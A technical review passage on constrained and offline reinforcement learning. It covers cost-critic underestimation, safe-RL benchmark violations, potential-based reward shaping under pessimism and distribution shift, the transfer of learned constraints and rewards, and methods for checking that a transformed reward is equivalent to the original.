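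If an agent underestimates the returns of all actions by the same amount, it still chooses the best one. An error in cost is different because the agent compares the cost with a fixed budget. According to *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a reward critic only needs to rank actions correctly, whereas a cost critic that estimates too low may produce unsafe policies. If the agent in the two-route example underestimates the cost of both routes by 0.2, the policy it chooses has a true expected cost of 0.7, which exceeds the budget by the same 0.2.

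Choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost can lead to underestimation even when the errors average zero. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is independently 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.5 three times out of four, so it averages 0.75. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 runs. It tested one method that limits the size of each policy update and one that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. Both consistently underestimated costs during training. Underestimation can also keep the multiplier too low, because the multiplier rises only when the estimated cost is over budget. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that significant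 underestimation caused methods that adjust a multiplier to violate the constraint when they learned from data collected by other policies.

The proposed remedies deliberately raise the cost estimate. Gao and colleagues add a cost in states that resemble remembered unsafe ones, and reduce it as training proceeds. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Wu and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in the cost, and acknowledge that this can reduce the reward. A correction larger than the error makes the constraint stricter than intended, and a smaller one leaves it too loose.

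### Violations in recent benchmarks

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe-learning methods, plus ordinary PPO (proximal policy optimisation) for comparison, on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each method trained for 500 million steps, usually with ten random seeds, and the average cost of a run had to stay below 25.

| Method | Treatment of the cost | Share of the 24 settings within budget |
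|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | Multiplier updated during training | 96% |
| FOCOPS | Limits on each policy update | 83% |
| PPOPID | Multiplier updated by a feedback controller | 79% |
| P3O | Increasing penalty when over budget | 71% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% |
| PPOCost | Subtracted from the reward | 50% |
| PPOSauté | Remaining budget added to the state | 25% |
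| PPO | Ignored | 12% |

A stronger theoretical guarantee doesn't predict a better place in the table. With an infinite penalty, Sauté's reformulation guarantees that every run stays within budget, yet the trained version usually exceeded it even on average. PPOLag was the most reliable, but it earned the highest reward among the safe methods in only two of the 24 settings, compared with eight for P3O. The benchmark doesn't separate cost-estimation errors from other causes, such as incomplete training. It also defines the constraint with discounted costs but scores undiscounted ones, which can raise the measured cost but not lower it.

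In the FormulaOne driving task, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trained FOCOPS, P3O and CUP with a cost budget of 25. All three stayed within the budget at the easiest level. At the next level, every run exceeded it, with average costs from 45.1 for FOCOPS to 133.0 for P3O, and none of the methods completed even one stage of the route. Training lasted only a million steps, with three seeds per method.

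An average cost doesn't show how often an agent exceeds its budget, or by how much. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods on a task with a four-legged robot. One went over budget in 18% of runs and the other in 36%, but the average excess over all runs was about 2.2 for both. In the runs that went over budget, the first method exceeded it by about 12 on average and the second by about 6.

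## What survives when the data are fixed

An agent that overrates an action can usually discover the error by trying it, but in offline learning the agent trains only on recorded runs and collects no new data. Offline learning suits tasks where experiments are expensive or dangerous. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains why ordinary algorithms do badly in this setting. These algorithms estimate the value of an action partly from the value of the agent's next action, which may be one that never appears in the data. If the network's estimate for that next action is far too high, the agent learns to prefer it, and no later experience corrects the error. Actions with few examples cause a similar problem. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) points out that an action recorded only once may look best by chance.

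The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly. The agent then maximises a cautious estimate of the return instead of the return itself, so a theorem about returns isn't enough to show whether a transformation is lossless.

### When a potential still cancels

Suppose a program keeps a table. For each recorded state and action, r̂ is the average recorded reward and p̂(s′) is the share of examples that led to s′. A discounted version of the 2020 paper's method, pessimistic value iteration, solves

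Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′)V(s′) − b(s, a)

where V(s′) is the highest Q in s′ and the penalty b depends only on the number of examples. Assume for now that the agent considers only recorded actions, and that every next state either has some or ends the run with a potential of zero.

If the designer adds potential shaping to every recorded reward, the average becomes r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′)Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Subtracting each state's potential from its values in the table solves the new problem, because the Φ(s′) terms cancel and both sides of the equation fall by Φ(s). For γ below 1 there is only one solution, so the program finds this one. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the agent's choices don't change. This holds even if the data misrepresent the environment, because r̂ and p̂ come from the same examples.

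Successor redistribution is less robust, because it preserves averages over the true probabilities but not over the sample. In the earlier example of an action with a 1% risk of collision, there is a 61% chance that 50 recorded examples include no collision. The estimated cost is then 0 under the original signal and 1 under the redistributed one, so the transformation changes the estimate, although here it improves it.

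The argument for potentials also requires a penalty that does not depend on the reward. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* uses one in its main worked case, but *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method whose penalty depends on the current value estimates. Such penalties grow with the spread of the next states' values. If an action leads equally often to states worth 0 and 10, the standard deviation is 5. Potentials of 0 and 10 on those states remove the spread and most of the penalty, so the action is rated higher relative to its alternatives.

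### Default values and clipping

An unrecorded action has no average reward, so a program may give it a fixed low value, such as 0 when rewards are never negative. The agent then prefers a recorded action worth 5. But if the state has a potential of 8, shaping lowers the recorded action's value to −3 while the default stays at 0. The agent now picks the action it has no data on, which pessimism is meant to prevent. Lowering the default to −8 in that state restores the original choice.

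For costs, a cautious method assumes that unrecorded actions have high costs, so negative potentials are the dangerous ones. If the default cost is 10, a recorded action that costs 1 looks safer than an unrecorded one. A potential of −12 raises the recorded action's cost to 13, which makes the unrecorded action look safer.

Clipping causes a similar failure. Pessimistic value iteration assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so it raises negative values to 0 and caps values at the number of steps left. Suppose ten steps remain and two actions are worth 5 and 3. A potential of 8 turns these into −3 and −5, which both become 0, and a potential of −8 turns them into 13 and 11, which both become 10. Either way, the agent can't tell the actions apart unless the designer subtracts the state's potential from both limits.

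The estimation method can also contain a hidden default. The 2020 paper fits values with a regularisation term λ that pulls them towards zero. In a table, this amounts to dividing the sum of N examples by N + λ instead of N. With λ = 1, a potential of 8 at the last decision of a run lowers the value of an action with 99 examples by 7.92, but lowers the value of an action with one example by only 4. The rare action therefore gains 3.92 relative to the common one, which may outweigh its larger penalty.

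### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), has no explicit default. To the usual squared error it adds, for each recorded state, a constant α times

log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions

where the sum runs over all actions. Minimising this lowers the values of actions that the data don't show, relative to those they do. If every value in a state falls by Φ(s), both terms fall by Φ(s) and the difference stays the same. The squared error doesn't change either, because shaping lowers its target by the same amount. Each table of values therefore has a shifted counterpart with the same loss and the same preferred actions.

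Shaping can still change the trained policy, because the CQL loss gives an unrecorded action no target value and only pushes its value down, with a gradient of α times exp Q(s, a)/Σ exp Q. That gradient never quite reaches zero, so the value at the end of training depends on where it started. Networks typically start near zero. If a recorded action is worth 5 and an unrecorded action starts at 0, the gradient on the unrecorded action is 0.007α. A potential of 8 lowers the recorded action's value to −3 and raises the gradient to 0.95α. CQL will probably correct the order eventually, but until then the agent prefers the unrecorded action, and that action's inflated value can spread to estimates for earlier states.

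### Adding a constant to recorded rewards

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) used this dependence on starting values deliberately in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. In an endless task, adding b to every reward raises all true values by b/(1 − γ), or 800 if b = 8 and γ = 0.99. A network whose estimates start near zero then underrates whatever the data don't cover. A negative b makes the network overrate it instead.

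The experiments tested this with CQL and with BCQ, which restricts the agent to actions similar to the recorded ones. The datasets held 10,000 recorded steps of simulated robots that hop or walk, and each setting had ten training runs. The experiments changed only the rewards and kept the published code and its settings.

| Algorithm and data | Effect of a positive shift |
|---|---|
| BCQ, two datasets | 8, 20 and 50 all helped, and reduced the decline that BCQ otherwise showed as training went on |
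| CQL, expert hopping | All three made learning more stable; 8 kept early learning fastest |
| CQL, mediocre hopping | 1 helped; larger shifts hurt |
| CQL, mediocre walking | 50 did much better than 8 |

Negative shifts made learning worse in all the main comparisons. Sun and colleagues present these results as learning curves without final scores, and acknowledge they have no theory for choosing the constant. The best value ranged from 1 to 50, and a designer who can't test policies in the environment has no obvious way to find it.

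Another possible explanation is that the shift changes the task. In these tasks a run ends when the robot falls, so adding a positive constant to every reward favors staying upright. With γ = 0.99, a shift of 8 adds 507 to the return of a run that ends after 100 steps and nearly 800 to that of a very long one. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of pessimistic starting values.

Bahrpeyma's 2026 discussion of offline shaping cites no replication. In it, Bahrpeyma warns that conservative value estimates don't make a learned or mistaken shaping signal safe, since shaped return may increase because of errors in the reward model.

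### Good policies from wrong rewards

Offline results can also look good when the reward signal is useless. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several hopping and walking datasets, the two algorithms proven to be pessimistic still learned good policies, in a few cases better than with the true reward. Negation is far from lossless, because it reverses the ranking of all policies.

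Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the recorded reward without leaving the situations that the data cover. If nearly all policies that stay within the data are good, the reward hardly matters. Data often have this property because of how people collect them. For example, recordings of a hopping robot stop when it falls, so the long runs are the good ones, and an agent that avoids running out of data also avoids falling.

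The effect disappears when the data allow many ways to survive. Every run of the simulated cheetah lasts 1,000 steps, and agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than agents that imitated the data. On a mixture of mediocre and expert cheetah runs, performance fell as the rewards moved further from the true ones. Agents trained on hopping and walking data from many different policies also generally did worse with wrong rewards than with true ones. Diverse data can therefore make an agent more sensitive to errors in the rewards.

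A good offline policy is thus weak evidence that a transformation preserved anything. Li and colleagues recommend also training with the three wrong rewards, and they measure a dataset's bias as

best return / (best return − lowest return from the three wrong rewards)

If the best return is 100 and the worst wrong reward yields 80, the bias is 5, and the choice of signal can account for at most 20 points. If the worst wrong reward yields 20 instead, the bias is 1.25, and the dataset is a far better test of the choice of signal.

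The same caution applies to safety results. Li and colleagues deleted every step with a nonzero cost from a safety benchmark's data and ran the two pessimistic algorithms without any constraint. The agents performed about as well as the best specialised method for each task, and their costs were generally low except in tasks that involve moving in a circle. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, but low cost in an offline test may result more from the choice of data than from the cost signal.

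### Fragments that stop early

Datasets often contain fragments of runs, where the recording stops before the run ends. Shaping leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the return of an n-step fragment, and this term can be large. Suppose two ten-step fragments start in the same state and have returns of 3 and 2, and the second stops in a state with a potential of 5. With γ = 0.9, the second fragment's shaped return is 2 + 0.35 × 5 ≈ 3.74, so a program that selects the best fragments for imitation picks the worse one.

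Grześ's rule of setting the final potential to zero fixes this only if the program counts no reward after the last recorded step. Many programs instead add an estimate of the last state's value. Because that estimate is learned from shaped rewards, it is already lower than the unshaped value by Φ(sₙ). The table gives the error in each case.

| Value after the last recorded step | Potential kept | Potential set to zero |
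|---|---|---|
| Counted as zero | γⁿΦ(sₙ) | None |
| Estimated from shaped rewards | None | −γⁿΦ(sₙ) |

The designer therefore needs to know whether each recording stopped because the run ended. Return decomposition has the same weakness because it preserves totals only for complete runs. In the earlier example of the key and the door, the rewards in a fragment that stops after step 3 add up to 9 after redistribution, instead of 0.

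Fragments matter for preferences too, because people often compare short clips. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under the earlier model of human judgement, noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward on every transition that can occur. Any potential that changes the reward on such a transition therefore changes some preferences. Suppose two one-step fragments each earn 1, and only one of them enters a state with a potential of 5. Shaping raises that fragment's return to 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and the predicted probability that a judge with β = 1 prefers it from 0.5 to 0.99.

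Shaping a reward with a potential doesn't change comparisons of complete runs if the potential is equal on all initial states. This covers DPO, which compares complete answers to the same prompt. A constant potential also cancels in comparisons of fragments if all the fragments have the same length, but Skalse and colleagues leave the general effect of length limits open. A designer who learns a reward from judgements of fragments should fit the reward to those judgements first and shape it afterwards. The designer can then use the shaped reward to train a policy, but shouldn't use it to predict or generate preferences between fragments.

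### Hidden causes in the data

More data don't help if the person or program that produced them could see something the learner can't. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* studies potentials learned from such data. In its example, a walking robot that has lost its balance must take a small or a big step, depending on a condition that only the demonstrator observes. An unskilled demonstrator always takes the wrong step, but a skilled one always takes the right step, so in the skilled demonstrator's data, whichever step was taken seems to work.

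| Source of the potential | Unstable | Stable | Bonus for becoming stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True optimal values | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Skilled demonstrator's data | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Unskilled demonstrator's data | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Proposed upper bound | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The proposed bound assumes the best conceivable total for cases the data don't cover. If the demonstrator chose an action 80% of the time with an average total of 3, and the best conceivable total is 10, the action's bound is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4. The state's potential is the highest bound among its actions. With several datasets, the method uses the lowest of their bounds.

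The paper tested this in grid worlds where wind can blow the agent into lava. In two of them, one demonstrator could see the wind and crossed a risky route only when the air was still, so the records made that route look safe. Potentials based on average, lowest or highest recorded values slowed learning, while the potential based on the upper bound led the agent efficiently to the safe route. In an empty grid, all the potentials worked about equally well.

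These agents went on to learn online, so a misleading potential slowed their learning but left the optimal policies unchanged. An agent that trains only on the confounded records can't correct them through online experience. If the records make the risky route look best, it will still look best after exact potential shaping.

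## What survives when the environment changes

Designers often prepare a signal in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it to train a policy in another. The new environment may have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities, starting states or rewards. A transformation survives the change if, in the new environment, training on the transformed signal leads to the same acceptable policies as training on the original. The table lists what must stay the same for this to hold.

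| Transformation | What must stay the same |
|---|---|
| Potential on the reward | The discount factor |
| Return decomposition that keeps every run's total | Nothing, if there is no discounting |
| Potential on the cost, with a shifted budget | The discount factor and the average potential of the starting states |
| Successor redistribution | The probability of each next state |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | The transition probabilities and the discount factor |
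| Fixed penalty in place of a constraint | Everything that affects the right multiplier, including the rewards |

### Potentials in a new environment

A potential cancels within each run, however likely that run is. A designer can therefore learn a potential in a simulator and use it on a real robot without changing which policies are optimal there, even if the potential is badly wrong. A bad potential can still slow training, for instance by drawing the agent towards a road that has since closed. The potential must be zero wherever the new environment ends a run, including at endings the simulator didn't have.

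Skalse and Abate prove a converse. If two rewards give the same ordering of distributions over runs from the same starting state, whatever environment might produce those runs, then they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. Ranking policies the same way in every environment is a slightly weaker condition and does not guarantee this. In their counterexample, both rewards are zero except for one action in one state. For that action, one reward is 1 if the agent stays in the state and 0.5 if it moves to another, and the other reward swaps these values. In any environment, both rewards rank policies by how often the agent takes that action, with later uses discounted.

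The program must apply the potential to the next state that actually occurs. If the reward may depend only on the state and action, a designer might add the average shaping term, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), which depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to a state with a potential of 10 50% of the time in the simulator but 10% of the time in reality, and all other potentials are zero. With γ = 0.9, the average bonus is 4.5 in the simulator and should be 0.9 in reality. If the designer keeps using 4.5, the action looks 3.6 better than it is. A reward model trained on simulated data can also learn the simulator's average potential without the designer noticing.

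### Rewards that agree only in training

Successor redistribution is much less robust, because it preserves averages over the next states of one particular environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when transition probabilities differ between training and deployment, any reward can be redistributed so that it stays equivalent to the original in training but has arbitrary average rewards in deployment. These averages can be chosen separately for each state and action where the probabilities differ.

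The proof solves two linear equations for each state and action. In the earlier example, an action causes a collision with probability 0.01, and its expected penalty is 1. Suppose that on a wet road the probability is 0.02. If x is the penalty for a collision, y is the penalty otherwise and L is the chosen average for the wet road, the equations are

0.01x + 0.99y = 1

0.02x + 0.98y = L

Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so such equations always have a solution.

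| Expected penalty on the wet road, L | Penalty for a collision, x | Penalty otherwise, y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the original signal) | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | −593 | 7 |

All three signals have an expected penalty of 1 on the dry road. On the wet road, the third signal gives the dangerous action an average reward of 5.

The numbers in the last row are extreme because the two roads are similar. If every penalty has to lie between 0 and 100, the expected penalty can change by at most 0.01 × 100 = 1 between the roads. Bounding the signal therefore limits the damage from small changes, while without a bound even the smallest change matters. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. They prove that if the transition probabilities differ anywhere between training and deployment, two rewards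 that are equivalent in training can be at distance 1 in deployment.

Two rewards can match in one environment and differ greatly in another, even if neither uses extreme numbers. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to move right, up and right, or down and right. One reward could be 1 for each of these moves. Another could be −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, so that trying to move right still earns 1 on average. If the new grid isn't slippery, moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

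Redistribution is impossible if rewards can depend only on the state and the action, but this restriction helps only if the true signal has that form. When the harm depends on the outcome, a penalty of 1 for the action itself is the middle row of the table, and it is only half the expected penalty on the wet road.

### Where runs begin

A potential on the cost survives new transition probabilities, but the budget shift that goes with it depends on where runs start. In the earlier example, the start had a potential of 0.4, so the designer lowered the budget from 0.5 to 0.1. Suppose half the runs now begin in another state, with a potential of 1.4. The average starting potential is then

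0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.9

The shaped constraint still requires C(π) − E[Φ(s₀)] ≤ 0.1, which now means C(π) ≤ 1.0. The true budget has doubled, although the designer changed neither the cost function nor the limit. If the new starting state offers the same two routes, the agent may take the short one every time.

The error can also make the budget too strict. With a potential of −0.6 in the new starting state, the average potential would be −0.1 and the true budget would be zero, which neither route can meet. A potential on the reward doesn't have this problem, because no budget depends on it. For a cost, the designer can recalculate the average whenever the starting states change. Having the program add Φ(s₀) to the cost of the first step in each run is safer, because each run then keeps its original total and the original budget of 0.5 applies wherever runs begin.

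### Folding a constraint into the reward

Researchers disagree about whether a constraint inferred from demonstrations needs to stay separate from the reward. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes that the reward is known and looks for a cost that explains why the expert didn't earn more of it. The usual method solves three nested problems, adjusting the cost, the Lagrange multiplier and the policy. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) merges the first two. Because the penalised reward is r − λc, the product λc can be learned as a single correction to the reward. According to *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a post by Hugessen, the simpler problem is equivalent to the original for a broad class of constraint functions, and solving it works as well as or better than the full method on simulated tasks.

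*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares reward correction with constraint inference, both in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations and in other environments. For a given accuracy, its bound on the number of samples grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴ for reward correction and as 1/(1 − γ)⁶ for constraint inference. The ratio contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9. Constraint inference has the larger bound because it must also estimate which of the actions the expert avoided would have earned more than the expert's own. These are upper bounds, so the true difference could be smaller, but reward correction also converged faster in the paper's experiments.

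A reward correction that explains safe behaviour in one environment can fail in another. In an example from Yue and colleagues, one path earns 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and a safe path earns 1. The expert takes the safe path. A correction of −1.1 at the unsafe state explains this choice because it lowers the value of the unsafe path to 0.9. In a new environment, the unsafe path earns 2.1 and the safe path earns 0.9. The corrected values are now 1.0 and 0.9, so the agent takes the unsafe path. A constraint that forbids the unsafe state would still rule out that path. Yue and colleagues derive general conditions for this failure. It happens when the change favours an unsafe action over the safe ones by more than the margin by which the corrected reward had favoured the safe ones.

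They also prove that under a hard constraint, which allows no cost at all, the inferred cost keeps the agent from taking any action, in any state, that violates the constraint and would have earned more than the expert's choice in both environments. If a hazard had nothing valuable behind it during the demonstrations, the expert's avoidance of it is not evidence that it is forbidden, and the theorem does not apply if the new environment places a reward there.

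The experiments used four grids with all the reward at the target location. That reward rose from 1 in training to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new environments, and the share of random moves rose from 5% to 10%. Reward correction led to unsafe policies in the new grids, while inferred costs led to safe ones that earned about as much as the expert. But much of the change was in the scale of the rewards, and a designer who noticed this could have multiplied the correction by the same factor. In the two-path example, any penalty above 1 explains the expert's choice, and a penalty of 10 would still have been large enough in the new environment. For a hard constraint, a large penalty may therefore provide much of the protection of a separate cost.

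With a budget on expected cost, no penalty is safe to reuse when the environment changes. In the two-route example, the right multiplier is 2.25. Suppose the designer builds this penalty into the reward, and the short route's reward on arrival later rises from 10 to 14. The short route's penalised return is then 0.9 × 14 − 2.25 = 10.35, compared with 6.75 for the long route, so the agent always takes the short route and its expected cost is 1 instead of 0.5. A separate constraint would still limit the probability of taking the short route to p = 0.375, and the right multiplier would now be 5.4/0.8 = 6.75. But if the designer had used 6.75 under the original rewards, the agent would always have taken the long route.

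Yue and colleagues' safety theorem no longer applies under a budget, because new transition probabilities can change how much cost a policy accumulates. The inferred cost still has the advantage that changes in the reward don't affect which policies are feasible.

### Constraints that belong to one vehicle

A learned constraint may not have the same meaning in every environment, although the case for keeping constraints separate assumes that it does. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. Suppose a driver crosses a forest without hitting a tree. The driver must also have stayed out of every state from which a crash is unavoidable, such as being a few metres from a tree at high speed. Avoiding the trees and avoiding this larger set of states lead to the same driving, so we can't tell from safe demonstrations which constraint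 the driver was following. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised inference method recovers the larger set, which depends on the vehicle.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it can't steer around the tree, the learned constraint forbids being within 25 metres of the tree at this speed. A truck that brakes half as hard needs 50 metres, so a safety filter that compares only the truck's current state with the car's constraint will intervene 25 metres too late. A planner that looks far enough ahead can still use the constraint, because the forbidden set contains the tree, and a truck that never enters the set never hits the tree. The constraint is safe but stricter than necessary for a vehicle with better brakes than the car.

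### Safe sets from several demonstrators

The demonstrators' own rewards are often unknown too. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that inferring a reward from such demonstrations can't guarantee safety. Policies that break the constraint may score as well under the inferred reward as the demonstrated ones, as they may with a fixed Lagrange multiplier.

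They also prove that a single penalty may not explain two demonstrators who share a constraint, even if their rewards are known. In the two-route example, suppose one driver receives 10 for arriving by the short route, another receives 14, and both receive 8 for the long route. With a budget of 0.5, both do best to choose p = 0.375. A penalised reward can make this choice optimal only if the penalty makes the two routes equally good, so the extra penalty on the short route would have to be worth 1.8 for the first driver and 5.4 for the second.

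Their method, CoCoRL, builds a set of safe policies directly instead of using penalties. It describes each demonstrated policy by its average discounted features, such as how often the driver uses each route. If costs are linear in these features, any mixture of safe policies is also safe, so CoCoRL accepts every policy whose average features match a mixture of the demonstrated ones. If one driver takes the short route in 10% of runs and another in 30%, CoCoRL accepts any rate from 10% to 30%. It rejects p = 0 because the drivers might also be obeying a limit on the long route. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is certain to be safe without further assumptions. If the demonstrators are optimal for sufficiently varied rewards, the lost return eventually falls to zero.

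The safe set also remains valid when transition probabilities change, provided the costs are still the same function of the same features and the limits haven't changed. Equal average features then mean equal expected costs, so any policy in the set is still safe. But the new environment may have no policy in the set. CoCoRL's constraints transferred safely in tests with grids and simulated driving, where methods based on inferred rewards often produced unsafe policies. Features estimated from a finite number of recorded runs contain errors, so the guarantee allows a small excess over each limit.

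### Learning rewards that transfer

A designer who wants a reward that works in other environments can collect demonstrations in more than one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, its optimal policy comes within ε of the best possible return on the true reward. They assume that experts maximize reward plus an entropy bonus or a similar one, and that rewards depend only on the state and action. Under these assumptions, an expert's policy in one environment determines the reward up to averaged potentials, which depend on the transition probabilities. Earlier work had shown that the policies of two experts in suitably different environments determine the reward up to a constant, but only if the designer knows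 both policies exactly.

With imperfect data, a slight difference between the experts' environments isn't enough to recover a reward that works in a new one. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, the agent earns 1 per step in a good state and nothing in a bad one. Its actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and almost none in the other. The experts' behaviour therefore gives almost no evidence of which state is better, and the true reward multiplied by −1 fits that behaviour nearly as well. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in the good state. Ignoring the entropy bonus, staying there forever is worth 10 with γ = 0.9. An agent that follows the reversed reward leaves whenever it can and earns only about 5.3.

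Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between two environments by an angle θ between their sets of averaged potentials. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, the loss in any other environment is at most a constant times

ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

When θ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound. In tests on a windy grid, rewards learned from two experts who faced different wind directions transferred better when stronger wind made the environments more different.

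A reward learned from a single expert also transfers approximately to environments close enough to the expert's. This result, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, covers only bounded rewards that don't depend on the next state, so it doesn't contradict the transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which allows rewards of any size that depend on the next state. But the result's constants are too large for a practical safety guarantee. With the usual entropy bonus, one factor is exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward and τ is the weight of the bonus. For R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 500 million.

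Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the program choose where the expert gives each demonstration. It first cycles through the available environments. Once its estimate of the reward is good enough, it picks the environment where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The loss in the available environments then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however many environments there are. In the experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The theory assumes that the reward is a linear combination of known features. In other environments, more demonstrations may not remove all of the error.

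### A different discount factor

Adding a potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged even if the transition probabilities later change, but not always if the discount factor does. Suppose the designer of the two-route example adds a potential of 25 on the short route, with γ = 0.9, and saves only the shaped rewards. The first step on the short route now earns 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, and the second earns 10 − 25 = −15. If someone later trains an agent on these rewards with γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 22.5 − 0.99 × 15 = 7.65 and the long route 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, so the agent takes the long route. With the original rewards, the short route would have been worth 9.9, and the agent would have taken it.

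When the discount factor changes from γ₁ to γ₂, a potential X on an intermediate state leaves an error of (γ₁ − γ₂)X, so a large enough X can reverse a preference however small the change is. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem can arise in any environment where actions affect the next state. Rewards inferred from demonstrations carry the same risk, because we can't tell from behaviour under one discount factor which potentials the reward contains. A designer who added the potential deliberately can avoid the problem by storing it separately from the original reward and recomputing the shaping term with the new discount factor.

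## Checking an implemented transformation

Someone who receives only the transformed signal and a claim that it is equivalent to the original has to test that claim. The first step is to write the claim out in full: which object the transformation preserves, for which discount factor and budget, how it treats the ends of runs, and whether it relies on particular transition probabilities or starting states. Some claims fail at this step, such as that of Gelo and colleagues, whose theorem and constraint treat discounting differently.

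The right test depends on what kind of transformation the implementation is claimed to be. For a return decomposition, the tester compares the old and new totals of each complete run and checks that no reward uses information from later in the run. For potential shaping, the tester checks whether the difference between the old and new signals is a potential term.

### Fitting a potential

Let D be the transformed signal minus the original. If the change is potential shaping, some function Φ satisfies

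D(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on every transition. This gives one equation per transition and one unknown per state. Least squares finds the Φ with the smallest sum of squared errors, and the errors that remain are the residual. Jenner and colleagues prove that any reward splits in exactly one way into a potential term and a remainder at right angles to all potential terms. The residual is therefore zero if and only if D is a potential term on the transitions tested.

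Suppose an agent can move from A to B to C and back to A, and can also wait in A. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potentials of A, B and C are 0, 10 and 20. One program computes the shaping term correctly, and another leaves out γ.

| Transition | D, correct program | D, faulty program | Best fit to faulty D | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 9 | 10 | 9.71 | 0.29 |
| B to C | 8 | 10 | 9.74 | 0.26 |
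| C to A | −20 | −20 | −20.23 | 0.23 |
| Wait in A | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | −0.77 |

For the correct program, the fit recovers the potentials exactly and the residual is zero. A lap and three waits both lead from A to A in three steps, so bonuses derived from a potential must have the same discounted total on both paths. Three waits add nothing in either program. A lap adds 9 + 0.9 × 8 − 0.81 × 20 = 0 in the correct program and 10 + 9 − 16.2 = 2.8 in the faulty one. Without discounting, the lap totals would be −3 for the correct program and 0 for the faulty one, so the check would reject the correct program and accept the faulty one.

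The residual can change which policy is optimal, even though the fit accounts for 99.9% of the sum of squares of D. Suppose the original reward is 1 for each wait and 0 for each move, so waiting forever has a return of 10 and circling forever has a return of 0. Under the faulty signal, waiting still has a return of 10, but circling has a return of 2.8/(1 − 0.729) ≈ 10.3, so waiting is no longer optimal. The tester should therefore compare the residual with differences in the original reward, not with the size of the shaping term. If no residual exceeds ε in size, the gap between two policies' returns changes by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is about 15.5 here.

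If the agent couldn't wait, the faulty program would pass, because the cycle alone gives three equations in three unknowns, which always have a solution when γ is below 1. The agent would also have no choices to make, so a bonus couldn't distort them.

Jenner and colleagues also describe a test that needs no fitting. They treat the potential term as a discounted version of the gradient in vector calculus and define a matching curl. The curl is the difference between the discounted totals of two different two-step routes with the same start and end, and it is always zero for a potential term. The example above has no two such routes, so the curl test can't detect the fault. If the agent can also wait in B and C, it can go from A to B in two steps by waiting first or by moving first. The faulty program adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the first route and 10 for the second, so the curl is −1. If the curl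 is zero for every such pair of routes, D is a potential term, provided that any two transitions from the same state can continue to a common next state. This condition holds when waiting is always possible.

Other claims need small changes to the fit:

- If the designer also rescaled the reward, the tester fits a positive multiple of the original reward together with Φ.
- If the claim allows successor redistribution, the tester first averages both signals over the next states, and the result then holds only for those transition probabilities.
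- Where runs end, the tester fixes Φ at zero.
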